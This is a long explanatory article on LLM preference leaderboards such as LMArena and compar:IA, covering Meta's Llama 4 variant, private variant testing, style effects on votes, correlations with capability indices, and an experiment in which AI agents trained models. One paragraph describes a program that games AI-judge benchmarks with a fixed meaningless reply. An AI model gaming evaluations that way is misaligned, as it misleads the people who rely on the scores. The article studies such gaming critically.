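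Style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting account for little of the difference between second place and 32nd. Voters may have liked its tone, or something else that style control does not measure. The thirty-place gap may also exaggerate the difference between the versions. The Decoder pointed out that score differences on the board were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

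LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". According to The Verge, Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained its models on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality people were seeing on services that had not yet set the models up properly. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both men could be right, because a company can pick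 a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions.

Capability tests placed the released version between its two Arena ranks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that it ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on the research group's capability index. It did much worse on long stories, answering 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens in a test by the fiction site Fiction.live. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model just above the experimental version on Arena, answered 90.6% correctly. The test took place within days of Maverick's release, so setup problems may have lowered Maverick's score.

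The experimental version's score probably reflected voters' preferences accurately. It was misleading because Meta used it to advertise a model that gave different answers. The programmer Simon Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that received it.

### Choosing the best of many variants

At the end of April, researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before Llama 4 came out. Google had tested ten between January and March. A company could enter variants under code names, see how each one scored, and release only the one it liked best, without the other scores becoming public.

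The researchers had data on 2 million battles and 243 models. They identified the owners of private variants by asking the models who had made them, so the counts are approximate. Cohere competes with the companies it criticized, and the paper discloses that the study began after Cohere noticed that one of its models was getting few battles.

Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten such variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, which means that chance typically moves it about that far from the true value. Some variants will be lucky, and the company will pick the luckiest. On average, its score will be too high by

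excess = standard error × e(N)

where e(N) is the average of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ten variants, e(N) is 1.54, so the best score will be about 15 points too high.

A model's rating has a standard error of roughly 10 points after 1,200 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, and about 6 points after 3,000.

| Variants tested | e(N) | Excess after 1,200 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
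|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |

Fifteen points is worth only about two extra votes in 100, but it can separate first place from tenth on Arena's text board.

This kind of excess shrinks as new votes come in, because the chosen variant's luck in the test doesn't affect the new votes. If the site combines 1,200 votes from the test with 2,000 new ones, an excess of 15 points falls to about 6.

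LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the excess at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, which assumes no ties. Ties make scores vary less, so the true figure should be somewhat lower.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger but inconsistent figures from its own simulation. Its summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants, while its main text says about 50 points from 20. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation only drew random scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose. The current version of the paper describes a simulation that generates battles and fits Bradley–Terry ratings to them. Even so, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. Chance doesn't produce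 that much variation after thousands of votes, so the variants would have to differ in how much voters like them.

### Variants that voters like more

Real variants usually differ, because developers finish training with several candidates that are good at different things. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10. The highest measured rating among ten variants will then be about 49 points above the average true rating. About 5 of those points are luck and will disappear with new votes. The other 44 or so will remain, because they reflect a real difference in what voters prefer.

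LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. This defense is reasonable if voters prefer the chosen variant because it is more capable. But if the variants differ mainly in tone and formatting, the company gains 44 points with no increase in capability. The votes alone cannot show which happened.

Cohere's researchers tested both kinds of selection on the live site. First they entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the scores' margins of error overlapped, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap.

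The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Each was slightly better on some benchmarks, and Cohere considered both good enough to be final candidates. The two versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Two equally popular models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version to the other. A company that cannot choose between two versions on capability can therefore gain several places by releasing the one that voters prefer.

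### Access to prompts and votes

Private tests also give a company data, because a developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it. Testing more variants brings in more prompts. Cohere's share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. One reason is that the site showed some models far more often than others. At their peaks, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the most active model from Reka, a startup.

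These data are useful partly because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. This weakens the argument that nobody can prepare for Arena because its future questions don't exist yet. But most prompts are new, so a company probably gains more from learning what kinds of questions visitors ask than from memorizing particular ones.

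The site also stopped showing most older models. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from battles without an announcement. The official list of retired models had 47 names. The removals affected 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

Retiring a model can distort the ratings of those that remain. In one of the paper's simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If D retires before the second kind becomes common, B's rating still benefits from its wins on the first kind, and B is never compared with D on the second. Arena's mix of prompts does change over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

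### Training on Arena data

The researchers then tested how much a company could gain by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere, taking none, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers following instructions, mathematics, programming and several languages. Each model trained on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128, and the researchers did not tune the settings to favor any of them.

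They tested the models on the MMLU exam and on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o chose between each model's answer and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | Equivalent rating gap with Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The model trained on 70% Arena data matched Llama, with a relative gain of 112% in its win rate. Its MMLU score was slightly lower than that of the model trained without Arena data. A model can therefore improve greatly on a preference benchmark without improving on a broad test of knowledge.

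LMArena objected that the 112% figure isn't evidence about Arena itself, since Arena-Hard has a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. The objection is fair, because the two benchmarks may not agree once a developer trains a model on Arena data, even though their rankings have a 98.6% correlation. The training may have taught the model habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. The experiment could equally have underestimated the gain available to large companies, which the researchers believe have five to ten times as much Arena data.

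The MMLU results are also weaker evidence than they seem. The score was lowest with 30% Arena data and recovered at 70%, so the small decline did not grow with the amount of Arena data and may be partly chance. MMLU also depends heavily on stored knowledge, which fine-tuning rarely increases, as the ChatGPT imitation experiments of 2023 showed. Training on Arena data could have made the model better at writing code or following complicated requests without changing its MMLU score. The researchers would have needed tests with checkable answers, on the kinds of tasks Arena users bring, to distinguish such gains from better style.

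In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that a program giving the same meaningless reply to every prompt could score highly on preference benchmarks that use AI judges. Human voters would reject such a reply immediately, so this was a weakness of the AI judges of the time, not of Arena's votes. It is another reason not to treat a gain on Arena-Hard as a gain in ability.

### Arena's replies and its rules in 2026

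LMArena answered most of the criticisms in 2025 and has since changed several of its rules. The current rules are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Criticism | LMArena's reply in 2025 | Rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only some companies knew about private testing | The policy had been public since March 2024, and Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025 | Any company may test several variants, with no stated maximum |
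| Companies can hide all but their best score | The site publishes only the score of the model a company releases, and the excess is small | Test results go privately to the company, and the released model's score is "preliminary" until it has enough new votes |
| The tested model may differ from the released one | Meta should have been clearer | Listed models must be available to the public, and Arena removes an early release that differs from the final model |
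| Some companies get more battles | The best models appear more often because users like them | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| Models disappear without notice | The site would mark retired models clearly | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

One dispute was mostly about definitions. LMArena complained that the paper had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. The lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama, whose developers publish the model but not everything used to make it. The current version of the paper counts both kinds, which together make up 38.6%.

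The rule on early releases directly addresses what Meta did. A company that puts a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that the Arena version is identical to the released one, make the model public within two weeks, and keep it available for at least 30 days. These rules prevent a company from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but a company can still tune a model for Arena's voters if it releases that model.

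The "preliminary" label, which Arena introduced in September 2025, addresses the problem that the highest of several scores is partly luck. An earlier version of the policy, from LMArena, marked scores as "provisional" only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and only until 2,000 new votes had come in. The current label covers every model tested anonymously before release, but the policy no longer specifies how many new votes are needed to remove it. The label cannot correct for a company choosing the variant whose style voters like best, because new voters will probably like that style too.

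The researchers had asked for two stronger measures: a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every variant's score. Arena has adopted neither. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that LMArena's first replies avoided the question of cherry-picking. Willison wanted a footnote beside each leading model saying how many variants its maker had tested and how the others had scored. Readers could then estimate how much luck had inflated the model's score, and see whether a whole family of models did well or only one carefully chosen member.

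Arena has made it harder to benefit from repeated prompts. Since July 2025 it has limited how many votes it counts on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. That month it also began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that the ratings represent all models more equally. The new weighting doesn't fully solve the problem with retired models, because no weighting can show how an old model would have done on new kinds of prompts.

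Companies still get data from private tests. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered them a sample of up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model. The current policy says Arena shares conversation data with companies to help them improve their models. A company that tests more variants can therefore learn more about what Arena's visitors ask and prefer.

### Income from the companies Arena ranks

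Private testing matters to Arena's business as well as to its rankings. LMArena had run more than 300 pre-release tests by the time it announced its first funding as a company. It now sells evaluations to AI labs, so some of its income comes from companies whose models it ranks. When Arena changed how it scores agents in September and October 2026, it addressed its explanations to "the community and our customers".

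*Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, argues that this arrangement encourages honesty. The commercial tests run on the same system as the public rankings, and customers would have little use for a leaderboard nobody trusted. This gives Arena a real incentive not to sell higher ranks, and none of the criticisms in *The Leaderboard Illusion* involve a company paying for one.

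Arena has less incentive to limit private tests. AI companies want to know which variant people prefer, and a strict limit would make Arena less useful to them. Publishing every score would also expose their failed experiments, which might discourage them from testing. Arena's policy does not list its customers or show whether they test more variants than other companies, so outsiders cannot check whether paying for evaluations gives a company an advantage in choosing what to release.

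## How closely preference ratings track capability tests

Style, voters' mistakes and tuning all affect preference ratings, but a rating could still be a good guide to capability if these effects are small compared with the real differences between models. To find out, researchers can check whether the models people prefer also do well on tests with answer keys. In September 2026 Simonas Zilinskas, Maayeesha Farzana and Christophe Benavent made this comparison for compar:IA, the French government's arena, in *What Wins a Vote?*. Their main measure of general capability was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI.

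### How the index combines different tests

One test can't rank every model. On a hard test all weak models score near zero, and on an easy one all strong models score near 100%. Different models have also taken different tests, so a simple average would favor those that took easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with both problems by estimating the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties together:

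score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The formula has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry formula, with a test in place of the opposing model.

Suppose α is 3 for two tests, and a model scores 82% on one and 18% on the other. Its capability is then half a unit above the easy test's difficulty and half a unit below the hard test's, so the tests are one unit apart. If another model has taken only the hard test and scored 50%, its capability is half a unit higher than the first model's. The formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy test.

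Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They estimated GPT-4o mini, the subject of the 2024 argument, at 1.66, GPT-4o at 1.77 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and at that rate GPT-4o mini was only two to four months behind the other two. Users who thought it was worse than GPT-4o were probably right, but the difference was small.

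Epoch AI keeps the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) up to date and has rescaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four tests to be included. The index leaves out arena-style ratings because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1. Any agreement between the ECI and an arena therefore can't come from shared votes.

When votes and the index disagree, the cause may be a weakness in the index. Developers can train models to do well on popular tests, and a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being excellent in its field. Ho and colleagues also think their tests lean toward mathematics and reasoning.

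### One general dimension and a possible second

The index reduces a model's capability to a single number. This simplification works fairly well. For tests with more than 40 results, the number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the same pattern in AI models released between 2019 and 2025. Researchers often measure the strength of this pattern with principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

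Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured about half of the variation in the data behind the ECI. All the main tests had positive weights of similar size, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on all of them. The second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests where models operate computers as agents, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini.

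Other analyses give the general dimension a larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a similar share, 76%, among 4,576 open models on six benchmarks. They also calculated how many separate dimensions the six scores amount to:

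effective dimensions = 1 / Σ λ²

Each λ is one component's share of the variation. The result would be 1 if a single component had all the variation and 6 if six components had equal shares. The actual result was 1.7.

The number of dimensions depends on the tests and the method. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 60 models on 44 tasks and chose a solution with eight skills, including understanding long documents and graduate-level reasoning.

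Researchers also disagree about what the general dimension is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that it often just stands for model size in such analyses. Epoch AI describes two other possibilities. There may be one deep ability that improves everything, or companies may be improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Either would produce similar test scores. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If abilities are separate, a company could improve what voters like without improving much else.

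### Formatting, length and vocabulary in French votes

Zilinskas works for compar:IA, and the study uses 137,293 decisive votes on conversations in French from the arena's July 2026 data release. The main analysis covers 116 models with at least 100 battles each. In about 11% of battles the conversation continued after the vote, so the researchers measured only the text visitors could see when they voted.

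They added style terms to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS had done, but with more features. One was vocabulary variety, the share of different words in each 50-word stretch, averaged over the answer. An answer that averages 35 different words per 50 scores 0.70. Measuring the share over the whole answer instead would penalize length, because longer texts repeat more words.

The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning changed when each feature increased by one standard deviation. The last column gives the change for two equally strong models when the calculation includes every feature.

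| Feature | Change in odds, formatting features only | Change in odds, all features | Win rate, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Length | not included | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Vocabulary variety | not included | +16.8% | 53.9% |

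If two models are otherwise equal, a 19% increase in odds raises the vote share of the one with more bold text from 50% to only 54%. The odds change from 1:1 to 1.19:1, so that model wins 1.19 / 2.19 of the votes. This corresponds to a lead of about 30 rating points.

As in LMSYS's regression, bold text had a smaller effect once the calculation also included length. A one-standard-deviation increase in length raised the odds by 45% among shorter answers but by only 6% among longer ones. The effect of vocabulary variety was nearly the same across several measures of it. Varied vocabulary may reflect good writing, but it may also reflect greater use of a subject's specific terms.

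Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In the formatting-only calculation, it raised the odds of winning by 30.1% (a 57% win rate) when visitors voted after a single prompt and by 7.4% (a 52% win rate) when they voted after two or more. Vocabulary variety had almost the same effect in both groups. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visitors may use formatting as a cue when they have seen little else of the models. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or read more carefully from the start.

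Correcting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. Models that format heavily, such as Mistral's, fell. The live site has its own correction for length and formatting, which in July moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the corrected order more believable because of what they already thought of these models, so, as Zilinskas and colleagues point out, its believability can't validate the correction.

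### Comparing the French rankings with capability tests

A better check is whether the correction brings the ranking closer to tests of capability. The researchers found 38 models with both a compar:IA rating and an ECI score, and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

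They did the same for individual benchmarks, including FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), LiveBench (a regularly updated mix of tasks), SciCode (scientific programming) and Aider Polyglot (programming in several languages). The brackets give 95% intervals for the change from the uncorrected ranking.

| Capability test | Models | Uncorrected | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for all features |
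|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 (−0.079 to +0.054) | 0.635 (−0.199 to +0.005) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 (−0.063 to +0.035) | 0.664 (−0.223 to +0.011) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 (−0.223 to 0.000) | 0.534 (−0.527 to +0.035) |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 (−0.485 to +0.097) | 0.358 (−0.412 to +0.272) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 (−0.367 to +0.209) | 0.303 (−0.806 to +0.182) |
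| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 (−0.149 to +0.073) | 0.336 (−0.364 to +0.022) |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 (−0.314 to +0.199) | 0.539 (−0.192 to +0.549) |

Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven tests, but every interval includes zero, so the true effect could be a small rise. The seven drops are also weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the comparisons share many models and several of the benchmarks are part of the ECI. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that with ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, so the results for the smallest groups mean little. Even for the ECI, where the measured correlation is 0.717, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85 by a standard approximation.

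By contrast, correcting for formatting slightly raised the correlation with all four LMArena rankings the researchers tried, for example from 0.701 to 0.773 with LMArena's style-controlled ranking for French. These changes were also within the margin of error. Still, the correction may make one preference ranking more like another without making it a better measure of capability.

The French votes' correlation of 0.717 with the ECI is about as high as the typical correlation between two capability tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. This comparison makes the votes look somewhat better than they should, because an index that combines many tests contains less random error than a single test and should be easier to match. The median correlation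 between the ECI and its own benchmarks is 0.90, though this is partly because each benchmark contributes to the index.

### Whether the correction removes bias or quality

If French voters like bold text regardless of content, and a model's use of it is unrelated to its capability, formatting adds noise to the ranking, and removing its effect should raise the correlation with the ECI. If more capable models use bold text because they organize their answers better, formatting is a sign of quality, and removing its effect should lower the correlation. The observed change of −0.014 is too small and uncertain to decide between these explanations.

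Both could be true of different models. One model's headings may reflect a sound analysis of how the parts of a problem fit together, while another model may use headings because its developer found that they win votes. The correction does not distinguish between these two cases.

The full correction lowered the correlation with the ECI by 0.081. Nearly all of the interval for this change is below zero, but the evidence falls just short of the usual standard. The drop suggests that length or vocabulary variety carries some information about capability, which may be because more capable models give more complete answers. The data can't show which feature was responsible.

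Models that formatted more had higher uncorrected ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but this would happen under either explanation. The researchers also compared battles among low-rated, middling and high-rated models. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 20.3% in the lowest group and 13.5% in the highest, while lists raised them by 13.8% in the lowest and lowered them by 5.4% in the highest. Formatting may therefore help weak models more, although the models were grouped by ratings that come from the votes.

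The ECI comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which matter most to the argument because they moved furthest on the live site. Neither had a matching ECI score. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish both rankings and run the kind of randomized trial of style that LMSYS hoped for in 2024.

### Correlations in other arenas

Researchers had measured this relationship before, with different models and methods. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024) argues that the lack of a standard procedure for comparing benchmarks can lead to invalid conclusions, so small differences between these results mean little.

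In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks that companies present as measures of safety or alignment measure capability instead. They scored 26 chat models on capability, using the first principal component of their results on 12 tests. Chatbot Arena ratings correlated with this score at 0.62, and MT-Bench, in which an AI judge rates answers to 80 conversational questions, correlated at 0.79. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so Ren and colleagues concluded that preference benchmarks largely measure capability. But their models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, then among the strongest open models, so part of the agreement may come from differences that almost any voter would notice.

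*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Arena ratings predict scores on capability tests. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, the researchers fitted a formula to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones.

| Information used for the prediction | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
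| Arena rating | 8.0 |
| Computing power used in training | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

The Arena rating predicted capability test scores much better than release date did, which is some of the best evidence that preference ratings carry information about capability. Newer models tend to be both more capable and more popular, which could produce a correlation even if voters ignored capability, but the rating reflects more than this general progress over time.

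The correlation between preference ratings and capability can depend heavily on how researchers summarize capability. For 13 models, Maimon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between Arena ratings and the average of their eight skill scores. A plain average of the 44 task scores gave 0.86, while a summary based on principal components gave 0.28. Scores on one task, answering questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, had a correlation of 0.97 with Arena ratings. With 44 tasks and only 13 models, though, the highest correlation is probably partly luck.

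General language understanding and specialist knowledge were closely related to Arena ratings, while numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning were only weakly related. Maimon and colleagues think voters underrate skills that take careful checking to judge, which fits the evidence that people often miss errors. Two models with almost the same rating, 1,322 and 1,316, had quite different strengths.

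Programmers' votes agree much less with tests. *Copilot Arena* (2025), a study of a platform where programmers compare models on their real work, ranked ten models. The rank correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, but 0.1 or less with most fixed coding benchmarks. Small models such as GPT-4o mini tended to do better on the fixed benchmarks than in these votes, so a test with an answer key can also make a small model look better than it is. The correlations may be low because everyday programming differs from benchmark problems, but they could also be due to the small number of models or their similar ability.

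### Why the correlation says little about the top ten

The correlation between preference ratings and capability tests depends on which models researchers compare. Almost any test or group of voters can distinguish a weak 2023 model from a 2026 frontier model, and each such pair raises the correlation. But people who read a leaderboard usually want to choose between models near the top.

Suppose an arena and a capability index both rank 20 models. They agree exactly on places 11 to 20, but the arena has the top ten in reverse order, so the most capable model is tenth and the tenth most capable is first. The differences in rank are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, each occurring twice, and their squares add up to 330. The correlation is

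ρ = 1 − (6 × 330) / (20 × 399) = 0.75

If the arena instead gets the top ten exactly right and reverses the bottom ten, the correlation is also 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 can therefore occur whether the order at the top is perfect or completely reversed. With 38 models, as in the French comparison, reversing the top ten and leaving everything else in order would still give 0.96.

A complete reversal is unlikely in practice. To estimate what to expect, one can assume that ratings rise with capability in a straight line and that the scatter around the line is the same for weak and strong models. The correlation within a narrower group is then

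r_group = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all the models and u is the group's spread in capability as a fraction of the full spread. The table uses 0.717 for r. Its last column shows how often the two rankings would put a random pair of models from the group in the same order.

| Spread of the group | Expected correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Same as all models | 0.72 | 75% |
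| One-half | 0.46 | 65% |
| One-fifth | 0.20 | 56% |
| One-tenth | 0.10 | 53% |

The top ten models plausibly span about one-fifth of the full capability range. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the well-known models they list ranged over 1.25 units. A preference ranking that agrees with the index on three out of four pairs of models overall might therefore do only slightly better than chance among the top ten.

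Narrowing the group of models can reverse the correlation between two tests. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between a mathematics test and a test of reasoning about stories across 4,576 models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. They attribute the difference to model size, since larger models do better on both tests.

For the same reason, a low correlation among closely matched models doesn't prove that voters ignore capability. If the ten models in Copilot Arena were about equally capable, votes and tests would produce different rankings even if both were reasonable measures.

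The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can't reliably order the top models either. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. Because the intervals overlap, the index would be weak evidence against voters who preferred Gemini. A disagreement between voters and the index is more informative when the gap in scores is large. Compar:IA's live ranking in July placed Gemini 2.5 Flash above Gemini 3.1 Pro, with and without style control, although Flash's ECI score was nearly 15 points lower, a gap equal to about a year of progress by the best models.

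## Training on votes in the RSI Arena experiment

The French comparison showed that models with high ratings also tend to have high scores on capability tests. A company that has just improved a model wants to know whether the new version is more capable if voters prefer it to the old one. The French comparison doesn't answer this, because ratings and test scores can be closely correlated across models even when gains in one are not correlated with gains in the other.

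Suppose three models have benchmark scores of 20, 50 and 80 and ratings of 900, 1,000 and 1,100. Their developers then train them only to write more attractively, with varying success. The ratings become 960, 1,000 and 1,130, and the benchmark scores don't change. Both measures still rank the models in the same order, so the rank correlation remains 1 even though no model became more capable.

Gains on two measures are sometimes correlated. *OmniVChat* (2026), which trains a model to converse about video and sound, evaluated the model on its own test set and on another with recordings of real people. Gains on the two sets had a correlation of 0.911 during training. But both sets test the same kinds of skill, whereas a vote and a math exam have much less in common.

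In the fall of 2026, Yue Huang and colleagues measured levels of human preference and gains in it in *RSI Arena*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. AI agents trained models, people voted on the results, and the agents then used the votes for further training.

### Ten agents and one base model

The ten agents each ran on a different model, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All started with the same base model from NVIDIA, which has about 30 billion parameters and could not end its own answers. The agents had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for their own model calls. They were told to train the strongest model they could, and that it would be judged on hidden tests and by human evaluators. The agents chose the data and wrote the training code without human help, and all ten produced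 a working assistant.

Here, the "DeepSeek-trained model" is the one the DeepSeek agent trained, not a DeepSeek product. All ten models started from the same base, so differences in size or original training data cannot explain their results.

The researchers compared the models with NVIDIA's own finished assistant, which comes from the same base model and ran with its reasoning turned off. On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the distance to that assistant a model had covered:

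progress = 100 × (model − base model) / (NVIDIA's assistant − base model)

On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the base model scored 14.6%, NVIDIA's assistant 66.0% and the Astra-trained model 46.0%. The Astra-trained model's gain over the base model was therefore 61% of the assistant's gain. A model's overall progress is the median of this percentage across 12 capability benchmarks.

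People voted online and at COLM, a conference on language models in San Francisco. They usually asked their own questions and compared two unnamed models, as on Arena. The researchers discarded votes from people who had not had time to read both answers. They also slipped in some comparisons with an off-topic answer, and voters chose the on-topic answer in 100 of 102. The first-stage ratings use 795 votes.

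### Ratings and benchmarks in the first stage

Benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, about the same as in the French comparison. The Astra-trained model was the best of the ten by both measures. It closed 76% of the benchmark gap to NVIDIA's assistant, and with style control their ratings were about the same (1,095 and 1,094).

The length of a model's answers predicted its rating about as well as its progress on 12 benchmarks did. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and this share ranged from 57% when the lengths were similar to 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. A model's median answer length had a correlation of 0.78 with its rating. With style control, length and benchmark progress each had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. Longer answers can also be better, so this doesn't show that the voters ignored ability.

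Among individual benchmarks, WildBench came closest to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.95. It uses an AI judge to score models' chat answers, and *WildBench* (2024) had already reported strong agreement with Chatbot Arena. WildBench's tasks come partly from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, as did most of the questions in a bank that voters could use instead of writing their own. The high correlation therefore shows that an AI judge can stand in for these voters, but it provides little evidence about whether either measures capability.

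Tests with checkable answers provide better evidence that the ratings reflect capability. Ratings correlated at 0.82 with SciCode, a scientific programming test, and at 0.77 with GPQA Diamond. Competition mathematics was the main exception, with correlations of 0.10 for the 2026 AIME and −0.30 for HMMT.

### The top mathematics score and eighth place

The Muse-trained model solved 66.7% of the AIME problems, while the next best model solved 20% and three models solved none. Yet the Muse-trained model ranked eighth of ten in the voting after style control.

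The model's agent, which ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, had trained it on long worked solutions. The model typically wrote about 6,500 tokens of reasoning before answering an AIME problem correctly. The voting site allowed at most 2,048 tokens per answer, so the model could not reason at that length there. In 8.6% of its battles, the reasoning reached the limit and the site forced the model to write a final answer. Voters saw only the final answers, which were often short or rushed.

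The habit also hurt the model on other benchmarks. Across all the benchmarks, 19% of its answers were still unfinished after 65,536 tokens. It scored only 10.3% on GPQA Diamond, less than the base model, because most of its answers lacked the final line that the scoring program reads. The voters were therefore judging a model that was excellent at one kind of problem but unreliable at others, under a limit that kept it from using its main strength.

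The correlation of 0.10 is also weak evidence that voters don't care about mathematics. The models attempted only 30 AIME problems, and every model except the Muse-trained one solved six or fewer. When scores are that low, one lucky answer can move a model several places in the ranking.

### Changes after the agents received the votes

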